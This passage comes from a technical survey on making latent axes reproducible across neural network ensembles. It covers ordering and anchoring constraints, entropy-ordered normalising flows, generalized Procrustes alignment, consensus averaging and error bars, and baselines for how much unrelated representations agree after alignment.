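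*Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed, 2026) also avoids random cuts. Its autoencoder, ODIN, reconstructs each input from the first coordinate, then from the first two, and so on, and adds up the errors. A second penalty discourages overlap between coordinates. For a linear autoencoder whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, the paper proves that this method gives the principal components in order, up to sign, provided the data have distinct singular values.

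They then trained nonlinear versions on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 2, with seven latent coordinates and ten seeds. For each coordinate, they summed the images, weighted by that coordinate's values, to get a characteristic pattern. Patterns at the same index had a similarity above 0.999 between any two seeds. This is strong evidence of a stable order, but each pattern combines thousands of images, so two coordinates could share a pattern and still differ on individual images.

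A second test used 144,000 light spectra from a diamond heated from 243 to 343 kelvin. ODIN was trained without temperature data, but in all ten runs its first coordinate tracked overall brightness and its second held most of the temperature information. Ordinary autoencoders spread the temperature information across different coordinates in each run. A linear regression on all five coordinates predicted temperature about equally well for both kinds of model, so ODIN affected where the information was stored but not how much there was.

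Axes with nearly equal variance are as much of a problem here as in sorting after training. Li and Blair (2021), in *Eccentric Regularization*, trained autoencoders on photographs of faces with a penalty that pushes the latent cloud towards a sphere, which removes the differences in variance needed to order the axes. They rotated each run's latent space to its principal axes and measured the angle between two runs' codes for the same image. Unrelated codes would be about 90 degrees apart. The average angle was 81 degrees with the strongest penalty and 48 degrees for a plain autoencoder. Reordering the axes and flipping signs reduced these to 69 and 38 degrees.

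### Pinning latent positions at chosen points

Researchers can require all ensemble members to place certain inputs in the same part of the latent space, instead of ordering the axes. *Latent-Constrained Conditional VAEs for Augmenting Large-Scale Climate Ensembles* (Shelton, Polewski and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten versions of ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. The model receives a location's latitude, longitude and monthly temperatures, and encodes the temperatures as three latent coordinates.

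They first trained one VAE on all the versions together. Although the versions shared an encoder, each occupied a separate region of the latent space, and the model could not reconstruct a version that it had not seen. They then trained a separate VAE for each version and chose a few geographic locations as anchors. Each anchor x has a fixed latent position z*, taken from a reference version or an average. The added penalty is

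λ E[max(0, ‖μ(x, y) − z*‖² − D²)],

where y is the temperature series, μ(x, y) is the encoder's mean and λ sets the penalty's strength. A code within distance D of its fixed position costs nothing, and beyond that the cost rises with the squared distance.

With D = 0 and enough anchors in different directions, no member could rotate without penalty. A positive D allows some rotation. If an anchor lies one unit from the centre and D is 0.1, a member can turn by about 6 degrees without penalty, so two members can differ by about 11 degrees.

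Shelton and colleagues fill in a new version observed at only some locations by predicting the missing latent codes from neighbouring ones and decoding them. Results were unstable with one training version and improved little with more than about five. Once neighbouring codes were more than a certain distance apart, the error grew with that distance.

Shelton and colleagues call the work a progress report and acknowledge that they checked only reconstruction errors and examples. They did not measure how well individual coordinates agree away from the anchors. Agreement at the anchors is weak evidence, because training penalizes disagreement there. The penalty also discourages real differences, since training would push two versions' codes together even if their temperatures at an anchor were unusually different.

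### Entropy-ordered flows

In *From Core to Detail*, Daniel Galperin and Ullrich Köthe fix the axes by constraining how each coordinate changes the image. They use a normalising flow, an invertible network with as many latent coordinates as each data point has values. Its decoder g turns a standard normal distribution into an approximation of the data distribution. Ordinary training maximises the probability that the flow assigns to the data, which does not determine the rotation of the latent space.

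Column Jᵢ of the decoder's derivative matrix, the Jacobian J, shows how each pixel changes with latent coordinate i. Galperin and Köthe add λ times the following penalty to the usual loss:

L_H = Σᵢ log ‖Jᵢ‖ − log |det J|.

The determinant measures the volume of the box whose edges are the columns. By Hadamard's inequality, this volume is at most the product of the edge lengths, and equals it only if all the edges are perpendicular to each other. The penalty is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when each coordinate changes the image in a direction perpendicular to all the others.

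In two dimensions, take a linear decoder whose columns are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 1. The product of their lengths is 2, and so is the area they span, so the penalty is zero. After a 45-degree rotation of the latent space, both columns have length 1.58. The product is now 2.5 but the area is still 2, so the penalty rises to log 1.25, or 0.22. If the columns had equal lengths, the rotation would be undetermined, as in VAEs. Galperin and Köthe prove that, for linear decoders, the complete loss recovers PCA up to order and sign if the variances are distinct.

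Computing every column at each step would be too slow for images, so training uses one randomly chosen column for each image. This estimates the penalty correctly on average, and each training step takes 2.5 times as long as for a plain flow.

#### Ordering by entropy

Nested dropout imposes an order during training, whereas Galperin and Köthe sort the axes afterwards. The score is the entropy of the data along each coordinate:

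Hᵢ = E[½(1 + log 2π) + log ‖Jᵢ(z)‖].

A coordinate that changes the image a lot has long columns and high entropy. The sum of these entropies, minus the average penalty, equals the entropy of the whole model. When the penalty is close to zero, the coordinates' entropies add up to roughly the model's entropy, as variances do in PCA. After training, a researcher can sort the coordinates by entropy, keep the first C and set the rest to zero. For C of at least 100, this gave less error on noisy images the flow had not seen than denoising autoencoders trained separately for each C.

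The main experiments used CelebA faces reduced to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour channels, so each image has 2,352 coordinates. Galperin and Köthe added fresh noise to every training image to stop the flow from memorising the training set.

#### Testing whether the axes recur

Their test of stability compares what the coordinates do to images:

1. Compute the Jacobians of two models at the same 256 images.
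2. Replace each Jacobian with the nearest orthogonal matrix, UVᵀ in the notation of Procrustes analysis.
3. Square the cosine between every column of one model and every column of the other, and average over the images.
4. Match the coordinates by optimal assignment, and count a pair as stable if its average is at least 0.5.

The second step prevents false matches. A few directions hold most of the variance in faces, so the columns of almost any decoder point partly along them. When Galperin and Köthe randomly rotated the latent spaces of two trained flows, 527 coordinates still passed the test as "stable" without this step, and none passed with it.

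| Model | Latent coordinates | Stable coordinates per pair of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1, 500 epochs | 2,352 | 154 ± 10 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1, 300 epochs | 2,352 | 121 ± 5 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 2,352 | 25.0 ± 3.6 |
| Best of four kinds of VAE (FactorVAE) | 32 | 15.7 ± 1.2 |
| Flow with nested dropout | 2,352 | 8.5 ± 1.8 |
| Plain flow | 2,352 | 0 |

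Comparing the number of stable coordinates is not entirely fair to VAEs, because a VAE with 32 coordinates cannot have 154 stable ones. About half of the FactorVAE's coordinates were stable, compared with under 7 per cent of the flow's. But Galperin and Köthe had tuned the VAEs for stability, and doubling the number of coordinates in two of the four kinds of VAE did not raise the highest number of stable ones. Many of the flow's other coordinates represent only the added noise, which is equally strong in every direction, so no training method could make those axes recur.

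The poor result for nested dropout is surprising, since its purpose is to fix the axes. The flow followed the design in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (Bekasov and Murray, 2020) and kept 100 coordinates on average. It did put the most important coordinates first. However, a rotation that mixes coordinates 50 and 51 affects the reconstruction loss mainly when the random cut falls between them, which happens for about 0.6 per cent of images. The loss may therefore penalise such rotations too weakly to separate neighbouring axes.

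An average squared cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, which is far closer than chance in 2,352 dimensions, but the two features in a "stable" pair may not be interchangeable. Entropy ordering also doesn't remove the need for matching. Among the 100 most stable features of one seed, a feature's rank typically differed by about four places in another seed, and only 55 passed the test in all five other seeds.

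#### The same values but different effects

In the nested-dropout flow and the FactorVAE, the leading coordinates correlated almost perfectly between seeds, but changing them moved images in noticeably different directions from one seed to another. As in the earlier example with coordinates (u, v) and (u, u + v), the effect of changing one coordinate depends on which other coordinates are held fixed.

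In a flow, this ambiguity disappears if the columns of J are perpendicular, because each row of J's inverse then points in the same direction as the matching column. The row shows which change to the image raises the coordinate's value fastest, and the column shows how the decoder changes the image when the value rises. So if two such models assign the same values to a coordinate everywhere, they must also move images in the same direction when that coordinate increases.

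The results depend considerably on the test. The nested-dropout flow has 7 stable coordinates when tested with Jacobians and 14.5 with squared correlations.

### What the constraints cost

Galperin and Köthe conjecture that flows with exactly perpendicular columns and independent latent coordinates cannot represent every data distribution. This unproven conjecture is why they use a penalty instead of a strict requirement. On CelebA, the model assigned the highest probability to unseen images with a moderate penalty (λ = 1), apparently because the penalty reduced overfitting. At λ = 10 the fit was worse and the decoder was almost linear. The generated faces had already become less realistic by λ = 1. Their best Fréchet inception distance, which is lower for more realistic images, rose from 19 at λ = 0.01 to 20 at λ = 0.1 and 24 at λ = 1.

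The penalty also suits some kinds of data better than others. A flow has difficulty turning a continuous normal distribution into separate clusters, such as the digit classes of MNIST, and keeping the grid smooth and perpendicular makes this harder. Faces form roughly one connected cluster, so the CelebA results may not extend to data with distinct classes.

Results were mixed on dSprites and Shapes3D, two collections of artificial images with known factors. The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more the best coordinate reveals about a factor than the second best does. The DCI score measures how far each coordinate helps predict only one factor. Higher scores are better on both.

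| Model | dSprites, MIG | dSprites, DCI | Shapes3D, MIG | Shapes3D, DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Best VAE on each score | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The low MIG on Shapes3D is partly due to how MIG is calculated. Hues form a circle, which the flow represents with two coordinates, and MIG counts any factor shared between two coordinates as poorly separated. This doesn't explain the weak DCI score on dSprites.

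Galperin and Köthe also measured how meaningful the axes were by scoring how well single coordinates isolated labelled attributes of the CelebA faces. The most reproducible axes did not score highest. The flow with λ = 0.1 scored 1.00, while the flow with λ = 1 scored 0.72, the same as the FactorVAE, despite having almost five times as many stable coordinates as the flow with λ = 0.1.

Some constraints produce stable axes that carry little information about the data. Galperin and Köthe removed the layers that let their flow mix all its coordinates, and about 1,830 of the 2,352 axes then recurred across seeds. Most of these were single pixels, which the network had never rotated away from. Fewer than ten of the network's 100 highest-entropy axes recurred.

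To check that the full model did not depend on the pixel layout, it was trained on images whose pixels were shuffled in one fixed order. With the shuffle reversed, a shuffled run shared about 66 stable coordinates with an ordinary run, and two ordinary runs shared 63. The features therefore do not come from the arrangement of the pixels. But every run used the same penalty, so this test cannot separate the penalty's influence from that of the data.

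The choice of constraint can also decide which axes the models agree on. In the four-input example, ordering the principal axes by variance gives A, B and C the axes that A started with, whereas ICA gives them a different shared set.

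## How do alignment and averaging work for a whole ensemble?

Most ensembles are trained without constraints on their axes, so researchers have to align the members afterwards. One Procrustes fit is enough to align two members, but ten members form 45 pairs, and averaging their codes requires a single frame that suits all ten.

### Aligning every member with a reference

The simplest method is to choose one member as the reference and align every other member with it. *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference* (2026) does this for networks that analyse cancer data. Each axis stands for a named biological pathway, so its index means the same thing in every run and only its sign needs correcting. The average activity of pathway i over k runs is

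āᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ sgn(corr(aⱼᵢ, a₁ᵢ)) aⱼᵢ,

where aⱼᵢ is the pathway's activity in run j and run 1 is the reference. If a run's values barely correlate with the reference's, chance decides the sign.

When latent spaces differ by a rotation, each member is aligned to the reference with a Procrustes map instead of a sign flip. The aligned members then share the reference's axes, so any label that holds for those axes can be tested on each member.

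However, the reference's own errors affect every comparison. Suppose each member's codes are a shared set of codes plus independent noise with variance s² per coordinate. Even with perfect alignment, the difference between a member and the reference has variance 2s², while the difference between a member and the average of all M members has variance s²(1 − 1/M), which is 0.9s² for ten members.

### Why separately fitted maps can disagree around a loop

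Another option is to fit a separate map for every pair of models. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* that translating a code directly from one model to another may then give a different result from translating it through a third model, even if each map works well on its own.

Members F and G, compared here with member A of the running example, have this problem.

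| Input | A | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) |

The best orthogonal map from A to F turns the points 11.3 degrees clockwise. The best map from F to G turns them 26.6 degrees anticlockwise, and the best map from G to A leaves them where they are. Applying all three in turn leaves A turned 15.3 degrees anticlockwise, when it should return to its starting position. Input 1 ends up at (1.93, 0.53) instead of (2, 0).

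Each fit is a compromise between the inputs, and points far from the origin influence it more. Inputs 1 and 3 dominate the fit between A and F, while inputs 2 and 4 have more influence on the fit between F and G. If the members were exact rotated copies of each other, applying the three maps in sequence would return every point to its starting position, so a loop that doesn't close is evidence that the members differ by more than an orthogonal map.

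Using A as the reference avoids the contradiction because the direct map from F to G is never used. But it leaves F and G 15.3 degrees away from their best match with each other.

### Generalized Procrustes analysis

In 1975 John Gower extended Procrustes analysis to any number of point clouds. Generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA) finds one orthogonal map R_m for each member, together with a consensus U, that minimise

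Σ_m ‖X_mR_m − U‖².

*Visualizing Representational Dynamics with Multidimensional Scaling Alignment* (2019) describes Gower's procedure, which starts from an arbitrary reference and repeatedly replaces it with a mean. For an ensemble, the steps are:

1. Centre each member's representation matrix. If overall size is irrelevant, scale all the matrices to the same norm. If their widths differ, add columns of zeros to the narrower ones.
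2. Choose a starting consensus U, such as one member's matrix.
3. Align every member with U by ordinary Procrustes analysis.
4. Replace U with the mean of the aligned matrices.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until U hardly changes.

Step 3 finds the best maps for the current U, and step 4 finds the best U for the current maps. The total error therefore never rises, and since it can't fall below zero, it must level off. But it may level off at a local minimum, as Saha, He and Khosla (2026) note in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, so trying several starting points is worthwhile. Saha and colleagues start from the mean of the unaligned matrices, which could be a poor choice when members have very different orientations, because the members' codes can cancel out and give step 3 nothing to align with.

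GPA also minimises the disagreement between pairs of members. Writing Z_m for the aligned matrix X_mR_m, *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which aligns the layers of a language model instead of separate models, gives the identity

Σ_m ‖Z_m − U‖² = (1/M) Σ_{m<n} ‖Z_m − Z_n‖².

In the example, GPA turns F 15.8 degrees anticlockwise and G 5.7 degrees clockwise relative to A. This spreads the 15.3-degree contradiction over the three pairs. The table shows how far each pair is from its own best rotation, and the total squared distance between corresponding points across all three pairs.

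| Method | A and F | F and G | G and A | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each pair | 0° | 0° | 0° | 9.72 |
| A as reference | 0° | 15.3° | 0° | 10.35 |
| GPA | 4.5° | 5.1° | 5.7° | 9.93 |

Separate maps have the lowest total but don't provide a common frame. Among methods that do, GPA has the lowest total if it finds the global minimum.

The translation of a centred code x from member m to member n is xR_mR_nᵀ. Going through a third member k gives the same result, because it only adds the factor R_kᵀR_k, which is the identity matrix. A code translated through any series of members and back to the first is therefore unchanged.

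#### The rotation that remains

GPA doesn't determine the orientation of the consensus. For any orthogonal matrix Q, replacing each R_m with R_mQ and U with UQ leaves all the distances unchanged. The members share axes after alignment, but those axes are as arbitrary as each member's original axes.

Researchers can settle the orientation by rotating the consensus to its principal axes, provided the variances along those axes clearly differ. They can also rotate the finished consensus onto a reference member they have already interpreted. This keeps the better fit of GPA and matches the consensus axes to that member's as closely as a rotation allows.

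#### Averages and outliers

Once the members share a coordinate frame, each input has M aligned codes, one per member, whose mean and covariance summarise the ensemble. VAEs need an extra covariance term because each member also encodes an input with its own covariance Σ_m. The total covariance is the average of the rotated matrices R_mᵀΣ_mR_m, which measures uncertainty within members, plus the covariance of the aligned mean codes, which measures disagreement between members.

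Disagreement among the members also shrinks the averaged code. In the example, the members' squared norms average 10.67, but the consensus has a squared norm of 9.56. An averaged code may therefore lie slightly outside the region where any decoder was trained.

A member's distance from the consensus can identify it as an outlier. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) built a consensus of 18 models from their codes for chest X-rays. Models further from the consensus agreed less with the other 17 (rank correlation −0.89). Averaging explains some of this relationship, because in an ensemble of M members, a member's squared distances to all the others add up to M times its squared distance to the consensus, plus a constant that is the same for every member.

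### Does a consensus work better than pairwise maps?

Achara and colleagues compared GPA with separate orthogonal maps on transcripts of talks in ten languages, using a different pretrained model for each language. The task was to find a sentence's translation in another language by looking for the nearest code. They also tested generalized CCA, which extends CCA to more than two models, and a corrected version of GPA.

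| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst pair |
|---|---|---|
| Separate orthogonal maps | 0.430 | 0.230 |
| GPA | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Generalized CCA | 0.487 | 0.288 |
| GPA with correction | 0.503 | 0.314 |

The consensus alone hardly improved accuracy. Its main advantages here are consistency and fewer maps, ten instead of 45. Adding an eleventh model requires only one more map into the existing consensus. In tests on image classifiers, this worked slightly better than fitting the new model to each of the others separately, and nearly as well as refitting the whole consensus.

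A consensus can help more when two models align poorly with each other directly. Achara and colleagues replaced 85 per cent of the images in CIFAR-100 with black-and-white outlines and chose two poorly aligned models trained on different views of the data. As they added ordinary models to the consensus one at a time, a classifier trained on one model's codes became steadily more accurate on codes translated from the other. The extra models probably helped by making the estimate of where each image belongs less noisy.

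The corrected version adds a small neural network, shared by all members, after GPA. For each input, the method scales the members' aligned codes to length 1 and averages their directions. The network learns to move every code towards this average, with a penalty for moving it too far. This improves retrieval, but it is risky for estimating uncertainty because the network learns to remove the disagreement that error bars are supposed to measure. Achara and colleagues found that ordinary GPA is the safer choice when the models are only weakly related, because the average direction is then unreliable.

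#### Retrieving an input is easier than matching its coordinates

Saha and colleagues applied GPA to 21 image classifiers and tested the maps on 5,000 images they had not used for fitting. They took an image's code from one model and looked for the nearest code in another. The nearest code belonged to the same image 64 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.02 per cent by chance.

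Individual coordinates matched much less closely, with a mean correlation between models of 0.35 to 0.53 across all coordinates. Retrieving the right image only requires its code to be closer than 4,999 others, which can happen in a high-dimensional space even if each coordinate matches poorly. The mean weights every coordinate equally, so those with the most variance may match better than average. Even so, high retrieval accuracy alone does not justify averaging and interpreting single coordinates.

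Saha and colleagues also scored each image by the average cosine similarity between its aligned codes. Images with high scores tended to be typical of their class, while those with low scores were often cluttered or ambiguous. The low-scoring images were much the same for convolutional networks and transformers, but scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones. The score is therefore a promising measure of how much an ensemble disagrees about a particular input. It was important to fit the maps on images other than those being scored, because a Procrustes fit can spread one input's mismatch over the others.

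#### Five language models

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) used GPA to align four transformers and Mamba, a language model that processes text without attention. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts and ran the main tests on the 160 in each set that were ordinary English prose. For each model, they averaged the activations over each text's tokens and used PCA to reduce the averages to 100 coordinates before applying GPA. They compared the result with least-squares regression between each pair of models.

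The table gives the accuracy of finding the same text among 32 held-out ones, where chance is 0.03.

| Layer | GPA | Pairwise regression |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, first set of texts | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Final layer, second set of texts | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 25 to 75 per cent of depth, first set | 0.26–0.40 | 0.56–0.67 |

GPA did better than regression at the final layer but clearly worse in the middle ones. However, the two methods differ in more than the use of a consensus. GPA allowed only rotations and reflections of 100 principal components, whereas regression could fit any linear map between up to 2,048 coordinates, using only 128 texts. GPA's advantage at the final layer may therefore come mainly from less overfitting. Achara and colleagues' results support this explanation, since GPA was barely better than separate maps when both were orthogonal.

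The restriction to orthogonal maps was probably too strict in the middle layers of the transformers, where two principal components held at least 98 per cent of the variance. A least-squares rotation mostly matches those two directions, while regression can stretch them and also use the weaker directions.

The consensus frame also depended on the kinds of text used to fit it. A frame fitted to prose had an accuracy of 0.90 among ten texts for commands and lists, but only 0.30 for mathematical expressions. Adding code and non-English text to the fit raised held-out accuracy on those categories from 0.45 to 0.84 and lowered it on the original ones by only 0.02. These tests used few texts, all written by the researchers, but they suggest that the paired inputs should cover every type of data the frame will be used on.

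#### Learning the maps during training

An ensemble can also learn its maps while it trains. *RECOVAR* (Efe, Adigüzel and colleagues, 2024) detects earthquakes with several autoencoders that encode 30-second recordings of ground motion. Each autoencoder has a 64 × 64 matrix that transforms its latent coordinates. The loss includes the average distance between the transformed codes of every pair of members, after each coordinate is centred and scaled over time. Earthquakes produce patterns that the members share, while noise mostly does not, so high covariance between members indicates an earthquake.

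This is a good use of an ensemble's agreement, but it would be an unsafe way to compare axes. The matrices don't have to be invertible, and the alignment loss could favour filling all 64 transformed coordinates with the one pattern that the members share most strongly. The method could still detect earthquakes, but it would discard most of what distinguishes one axis from another.

### The Degeneracy Distillery

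*The Degeneracy Distillery* (Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) uses an aligned ensemble to find better parameters for scientific models. Two parameters are degenerate if changing one has nearly the same effect on the data as changing the other. For example, the temperature of an electric heater may depend on voltage V and current I only through their product, so temperature readings cannot determine V and I separately.

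The method measures degeneracy with the Fisher information matrix F. For a small parameter change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of the data is about ½δᵀFδ. The data hardly constrain directions in which this value is close to zero.

The aim is to replace the original parameters θ with new coordinates η(θ) for which the Fisher matrix is the identity, so that equal steps along any coordinate change the data equally. A neural network computes η. If J is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to θ, the Fisher matrix in the new coordinates is F′ = J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹, and the loss is

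‖F′ − I‖² + ‖F′⁻¹ − I‖².

This loss doesn't determine the coordinates completely. Adding a constant to η leaves J unchanged. Rotating η by an orthogonal matrix Q changes F′ to QF′Qᵀ, but

‖QF′Qᵀ − I‖ = ‖Q(F′ − I)Qᵀ‖ = ‖F′ − I‖,

and the same holds for the inverse. Each network's coordinates are therefore identified only up to a shift and an orthogonal map.

Makinen and colleagues train an ensemble of networks, typically 10 to 20, to estimate F from simulated data. They fit one coordinate network to the average estimate, copy it, and fine-tune each copy on a different member's estimate. Because the copies start from the same weights, their frames are probably similar before any alignment. Coordinate networks trained from independent seeds would be a harder test of the alignment.

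#### Two ways to align the coordinates

The first method chooses one member as the reference and rotates its coordinates so that, at a chosen parameter setting, they point along the leading eigenvector of a Fisher matrix weighted by its uncertainty. It then centres every member's outputs and uses the Kabsch algorithm to rotate them onto the reference's. The loss allows reflections, but the Kabsch algorithm excludes them, so it could not correct a mirrored member.

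The second method compares derivatives instead of outputs. For member i, it finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

Σ_b w_b ‖RJ_b⁽ⁱ⁾ − J_b⁽⁰⁾‖²,

where J_b⁽ⁱ⁾ is the member's derivative matrix at parameter setting b, J_b⁽⁰⁾ is the reference's, and w_b is an optional weight. The solution is again R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σ_b w_b J_b⁽⁰⁾J_b⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ. This version allows reflections. Makinen and colleagues report that it is much more stable for coordinates that vary so little that noise dominates their values. Derivatives contain no information about constant shifts, so those still have to be removed by centring.

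#### Choosing a basis

The members share a frame, but its orientation still comes from the reference. Makinen and colleagues therefore apply the same additional rotation to every member. They measure how much the reference's derivatives vary across parameter settings and order the axes from most to least variable. A coordinate that depends linearly on θ has constant derivatives, so it comes last. Finally, they use the eigenvectors of the average Fisher matrix to fix the signs.

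#### The mean and the error bar

For each parameter setting, the ensemble's value of coordinate a and its error bar are

η̄ᵃ = Σᵢ wᵢ η⁽ⁱ⁾ᵃ,

δηᵃ = √[Σᵢ wᵢ (η⁽ⁱ⁾ᵃ − η̄ᵃ)²], with wᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ).

Lᵢ is member i's loss on validation data, so members with lower loss get more weight. The difference in weight is often small. For example, two members with losses of 1.0 and 1.1 get weights of 0.52 and 0.48. The error bar is the spread of the members, not the standard error of their mean, so it doesn't shrink towards zero as the ensemble grows.

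Without alignment, the error bar would include differences in orientation. If two equally weighted members differ only by a 10-degree rotation and one gives the coordinates (3, 0), the second coordinate would have an error bar of 0.26.

Symbolic regression uses the means η̄ᵃ and error bars δηᵃ to search for a short formula for each coordinate. A standard Gaussian loss divides the squared difference between the formula and η̄ᵃ by (δηᵃ)², so the formula has to fit most closely where the ensemble members agree. The error bars also affect the choice of the final formula, which balances accuracy against length.

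The choice of basis matters at this stage because symbolic regression treats each coordinate separately and does not account for correlations between their errors. Rotating the shared frame keeps the sum of the squared error bars the same but redistributes it among the coordinates. For example, after a 45-degree rotation, independent errors of 0.3 and 0.1 become two errors of 0.22 with a correlation of 0.8.

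On the Rosenbrock function, where the correct formulas are known, the method consistently recovered them. Estimating the original parameters through the new coordinates then took up to ten times fewer simulations. The method was less exact on the heater, where V and I were each between 1 and 2. It found coordinates based on V + I and V − I instead of the product VI. The sum follows the product closely over that range, but V = 1, I = 2 and V = I = 1.5 both have a sum of 3, while their products are 2 and 2.25.

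### How much disagreement comes from the coordinates?

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* includes experiments that Mager, Maiorca and Hansen first published in 2024 on the spread of an ensemble's latent codes. They divide the observed variance for each input into two parts,

σ_O² = σ_R² + σ_M²,

where σ_R² comes from the members' different coordinate systems and σ_M² from real differences in what they learned. The sum assumes that the two sources are independent.

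They don't measure σ_R² directly. Instead, they compare the spread within each input's codes with the spread between inputs. If xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is member j's code for input i, x̄ᵢ is the average code for that input, and x̄ is the average over all n inputs, then

σ_W² = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ − x̄ᵢ‖²,

σ_B² = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖x̄ᵢ − x̄‖²,

ρ = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²).

A value of ρ near 1 means the members place each input in nearly the same position. For A and B in the running example, ρ is 0.33 with the original coordinates and 1 after alignment, so all their apparent disagreement comes from the coordinates.

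The experiments used two kinds of image classifier, VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, on CIFAR-100. For each kind, the researchers trained three networks from different seeds and connected each pair by a curve through weight space, fitted to keep the training loss low. They sampled 21 networks along each curve and computed ρ for the last hidden layer, using both the original coordinates and the anchor-based relative representations of Moschella and colleagues.

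Relative coordinates gave a higher ρ except for VGG-16 with Euclidean distances to the anchors, where they did worse along roughly the first half of the curve. The results indicate that part of the members' disagreement comes from their coordinates rather than from the input. An error bar computed from the original coordinates would therefore overstate how uncertain the ensemble is about an image.

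The size of that part is harder to establish. Cosine similarity ignores the length of codes but changes when the latent space is stretched unevenly, so it can hide real differences between members and still count arbitrary ones as disagreement. It also exaggerates disagreement about codes close to the origin, whose directions change easily. The best similarity measure was cosine similarity for VGG-16 but Euclidean distance for PreResNet-110.

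The published formula for σ_W² sums the members' squared deviations without dividing by the number of members, so ρ falls as the ensemble grows even if the typical deviation stays the same. If σ_B² is 1 and each member contributes 0.05 to σ_W², ρ is 0.91 for two members and 0.49 for 21. This doesn't affect comparisons between coordinate systems for ensembles of equal size, but it could explain some of the decline in ρ as the researchers added networks along each curve.

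In most cases, ρ fell fastest near the middle of the curve, which the thesis gives as a reason to draw ensemble members from there. But the networks in the middle also made more errors, so some of the extra disagreement may come from worse models rather than useful diversity.

The tropical Pacific ensemble would suit a similar comparison. Computing the spread of its 50 members after the best reordering, and again after GPA, would show how much of their disagreement a rotation can remove.

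### Aligning draws in Bayesian statistics

Bayesian statisticians meet the same problem within a single model. They often draw thousands of parameter settings from the posterior distribution to show which values are plausible given the data. If the model doesn't determine its axes, each draw may have a different orientation, as each member of an ensemble does.

Factor analysis is a simple case. Liang, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Integrative Factor Analysis Methods, with Application in Nutrition and Genomics Data*, write the model as

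y = Φf + ε,

where y is a list of measurements, f is a shorter list of independent standard normal factors, Φ holds the loadings that connect them, and ε is noise with a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. The covariance of y is ΦΦᵀ + Ψ. Replacing Φ with ΦQ, where Q is orthogonal, leaves it unchanged because ΦQQᵀΦᵀ = ΦΦᵀ.

Averaging the loadings over draws with different orientations would pull them towards zero, even if every draw implied the same covariance. One solution is to align the draws of Φ first by Procrustes analysis. Another is to average ΦΦᵀ, which needs no alignment but doesn't describe individual factors. Some models try to reduce the ambiguity in orientation. Perturbed factor analysis, one of the methods Liang and colleagues compare, gives the factors unequal variances to help distinguish their axes.

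*A latent space network model for dynamic neural latent embedding* (Rastelli and Chen, 2026) aligns draws of latent positions. The model places areas of a mouse's brain in a plane and represents the interaction between two areas by the dot product of their positions. Areas that lie in the same direction from the origin excite each other, and areas in opposite directions inhibit each other. Rotations and reflections preserve dot products, so the data can't determine the orientation of the plane. Shifts change dot products, so the origin has a meaning in this model, and centring the positions before alignment would be a mistake.

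Rastelli and Chen rotate each draw to match a reference, the most probable configuration, and then average the draws. Alignment doesn't make every average sensible, because each draw gets a single rotation for all its points, and one area's position can still vary along an arc around the origin. The ordinary mean of points on such an arc lies too close to the origin. If the points are spread evenly over 120 degrees at a distance of 1 from the origin, their mean is at a distance of only 0.83.

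To avoid this, Rastelli and Chen average each area's distance from the origin and its angle separately. Averaging angles also needs care, because 10 and 350 degrees are only 20 degrees apart on a circle but their arithmetic mean is 180.

Neural network ensembles can have the same difficulty. In Nielsen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, trucks lay between different neighbours in different runs. Applying one rotation to each member would not correct that, and the average position for trucks might fall where no member has them. Plotting the aligned codes of a few inputs before averaging can reveal such arcs and separate clusters, which a mean and an error bar would hide.

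## How can one tell a real correspondence from a fitted one?

Aligning two models means choosing the map that maximizes their agreement, so even unrelated models agree somewhat after alignment. In the simplest case, each model has one latent coordinate, and the only choice is whether to flip the sign of one of them. Two unrelated coordinates have an average correlation of zero, but flipping the sign whenever the correlation is negative raises that average to about 0.80/√n over n inputs, or 0.16 for 25 inputs. Rotating many coordinates allows far more choices, which raises the agreement between unrelated models further.

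### How well noise aligns

Let X and Y be two centred representation matrices with n inputs and d coordinates each, and let σ₁, …, σ_d be the singular values of XᵀY. Define their overlap as

(σ₁ + … + σ_d) / (‖X‖‖Y‖).

This is the cosine of the angle that Williams and colleagues use as a distance. It equals 1 if a rotation and a change of scale turn one cloud into the other.

Now fill both matrices with independent standard normal numbers. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products with mean 0 and variance 1, so it behaves like a normal number with standard deviation √n. The singular values of a large d × d matrix of standard normal numbers follow the quarter-circle law: they lie between 0 and about 2√d, with a mean of 8√d/(3π), or 0.85√d. Those of XᵀY are √n times larger, so all d of them add up to about 0.85·d·√(nd). The norms ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ are each about √(nd). Dividing gives

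overlap ≈ 0.85 √(d/n).

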